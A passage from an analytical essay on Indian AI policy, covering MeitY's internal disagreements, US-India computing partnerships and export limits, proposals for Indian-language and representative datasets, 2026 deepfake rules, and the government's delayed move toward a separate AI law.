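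The government's internal disagreements also support the recommendation. An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the March 2024 advisory, which briefly required permission for unreliable AI models, resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's idea. Another official involved in AI policy thought MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. A company trying to predict Indian policy had to guess which part of the government would prevail. Shared definitions would not settle such disputes, but requiring ministries to agree before any of them issued an order might have prevented the confusion that March.

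Nandi and colleagues name the US-India technology initiative iCET, a separate US-India partnership on AI, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international forum. They want India's institutions to be able to support these agreements. In the computing chapter, Nandi suggests that agreements such as iCET could include a share of time on American supercomputers. A researcher in Chennai could then train a model too large for any machine available in India. India would need to decide who gets the time, and probably to convince the US that nobody was passing the results or the technology to China.

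Partnership gives India more computing power but leaves it dependent on its partner. In the month the chapter appeared, the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, but in June 2026 it restricted Anthropic's strongest models to Americans. Both restrictions came while India had a partnership with the US. A sensible policy would use American chips and models while they are available, but ensure that essential services can run without them.

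### The data India has to supply

Chandola's own chapter, "Data as Fuel for AI Aspirations", argues more concretely for attention to Indian conditions. He finds that Indian policy has mostly opened up the government's own data. By December 2024, one official platform had more than 4,700 datasets from 53 ministries. But much of the most useful data is private, and large technology companies often control it through deals with publishers and purchases from data brokers. Chandola wants India to develop other sources of data for its start-ups and researchers.

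Chandola asks for high-quality datasets in Indian languages as well as English, and for government data that represents all sections of society. A farmer who speaks Bhojpuri and has no smartphone, for example, leaves few digital records, so a model trained on such records will have little data about people like her and may give her bad advice about crops or credit. If India copied the EU's duty to check training data for bias, a company might discover that its data left her out and still have nothing better to use. Someone would have to record speech in her language and collect data on farms like hers, and Chandola thinks the state should ensure that this happens. He also wants the state to improve internet access so that fewer people are missing from the data.

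Chandola's other requests concern unfinished government work. Officials released a draft policy on data access in 2022, withdrew it after criticism and published a replacement that May. The 2023 budget promised to introduce the new policy, but it was still a draft when Chandola wrote. He wanted the government to finish it and to open the data management office that would set common standards. He also wanted the government to quickly launch a national platform for AI datasets, which it did in March 2025.

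Chandola says less about the dangers of collecting more data. Data that helps a model serve poor families can also give the police and welfare officials more information about them. He asks the government to address concerns about privacy and security, but proposes no limits on how it may use the data it collects. An activist told Mohanty and Sahu that the government's own use of AI needed immediate intervention because it was more likely to affect people's legal rights, and called for a review of facial recognition in public services. None of the four recommendations in the 2025 chapter addresses the government's own use of AI.

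### From guidelines towards a law

In February 2026 the government made binding rules for AI-made or altered sound and images that appear real. It did this by amending the IT Rules, which set out what online platforms must do under the Information Technology Act. Platforms such as X and Instagram must remove such content within three hours of an order from a court or competent authority, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The amended rules' definition of this content leaves out routine editing, changes that improve accessibility, and educational or design work done in good faith. The government has also proposed that labels on AI-made video stay visible for its whole length.

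The three-hour limit starts with an order from the state, near the top of the pyramid. This is reasonable for deepfakes, which can do most of their damage within a day, before anyone has tried persuasion. But platforms have little time to question a mistaken order, so the rule relies heavily on officials to issue correct ones.

The ministry turned towards a separate law in the summer. In June, Vaishnaw, MeitY's minister, said that India's information technology law was written well before the rise of AI and that a new legal framework might be necessary. On 3 July, S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, agreed that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", but he would not give a date.

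On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month. He wanted it to focus on safety and also address deepfakes and skills, the news agency IANS reported in *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He thought legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", a mixture of law and technical safeguards, with industry mainly responsible for managing the risks. Two weeks later he told a conference in New Delhi that the risks of AI now warranted a law, but he described no specific duties for companies, according to EconoTimes.

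Nandi and colleagues had recommended a regulator with enforcement powers almost two years earlier, but there is no evidence that they influenced this change. Chandola's later work for the AI summit's secretariat was on human capital, not regulation.

The promised consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, at a time of global concern about AI and encryption. The government has therefore not yet said whether it will propose a central regulator, or what would happen to a company that broke the new law.
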